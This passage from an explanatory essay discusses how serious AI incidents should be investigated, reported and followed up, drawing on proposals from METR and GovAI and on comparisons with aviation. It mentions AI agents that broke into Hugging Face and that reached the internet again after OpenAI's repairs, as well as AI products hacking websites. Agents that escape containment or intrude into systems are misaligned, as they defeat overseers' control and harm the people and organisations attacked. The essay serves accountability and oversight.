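Even a limited inquiry can uncover something new. Anthropic found the fourth intrusion while collecting transcripts for METR. It might have found the intrusion anyway, but the request gave someone a reason to look.

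According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations into the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. It wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In a deeper investigation, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts first, as air accident investigators do in a preliminary report.

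GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. Including testing matters because most of the known cases of 2026 happened in tests. An earlier proposal, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), compares frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation and calls for a legally mandated system, but that system would cover only incidents after deployment and so would have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

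### The case against wider duties

Besides avoiding embarrassment, companies have a commercial reason to limit investigators' access, because transcripts and training data can reveal how a developer builds its models, which a competitor could use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, answers that investigators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also guard their intellectual property. The comparison is sound on confidentiality, but aircraft makers are used to sharing design documents with a regulator, and AI developers have no comparable body they trust to keep such material confidential.

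Security is a better reason for keeping some details private. Attackers could use a full account of how an agent escaped as instructions, and a central store of such accounts would be an obvious target. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, accordingly stresses getting information to "the right sets of actors". Member companies have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other. Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they use this agreement unclear, so outsiders can't judge whether a warning from one company has ever prevented a failure at another. Still, the security argument supports private reports to an authority rather than no reports at all.

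Liability is harder to deal with. A candid report may state exactly what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguard fell short. Hoefer points out that those details would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. The lawyer writing in National Law Review advises companies to consider having counsel direct investigations so that legal privilege protects them. This is sensible for a company, but it could keep the most useful documents from everyone else.

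Government officials have both stressed companies' responsibility for their AI products and discussed legal protection for those who report attacks. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." At its November meeting, his task force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. American aviation's confidential reporting scheme offers pilots similar protection. But a pilot risks losing a licence, whereas a company may be sued by the people its product harmed. Protection from a regulator's fine would not prevent such lawsuits, and barring them would be unfair to the victims.

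Investigations also cost money. The AI analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts used about $400,000 in credits. At the same price, the 44 incidents in METR's report would cost

44 × $400,000 = $17.6 million.

Most investigations would cost far less because few involve 1,200 agents, and large AI developers could afford even one that did. Skilled investigators are probably scarcer than money. Only three people conducted the OpenAI inquiry, and they worked until ten at night. An authority that received hundreds of near-miss reports would have to choose a few to investigate and only count the rest.

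### Who checks the repair?

American accident investigators keep public histories of their recommendations, but no AI incident recommendation seems to have one. Developers announce what they intend to change, and usually they are also the ones who later say they have changed it. After the visa applications, for example, Anthropic told the White House task force that the activity had stopped. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face incident together with a plan to strengthen its security.

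The closest thing to a follow-up concerns the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released a better version after outside researchers criticised the first, but almost three years later, by Epic's count, fewer than half of the organisations using either version had adopted the new one. That count excludes hospitals that had stopped using the model, though stopping may also have been a reasonable response.

A developer can sincerely say that a problem is fixed when it is not. OpenAI's repairs in early July did not stop its agents from reaching the internet again through the rebuilt server. The October practices call for developers to confirm, before restarting, that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. Replaying the original route might have reassured OpenAI, because that route was closed. A better test would have been to let fresh agents attempt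 the same tasks many times under close watch, to see whether they could find another route.

GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, and having someone check that they do. Auditors could do the checking. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while the government can still verify compliance and pursue enforcement (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further than Illinois and have licensed auditors judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. According to Transformer, the draft would not force companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, although a congressional aide said the final bill would. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, including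 any state reporting rules that count as such laws.

METR or another investigator could already number its recommendations, ask the developer after six months what it had done about each one, and publish the list with the developer's replies. A reply such as "adopted in September, tested by an outside firm" would reveal no trade secrets, and a missing reply would also be informative.
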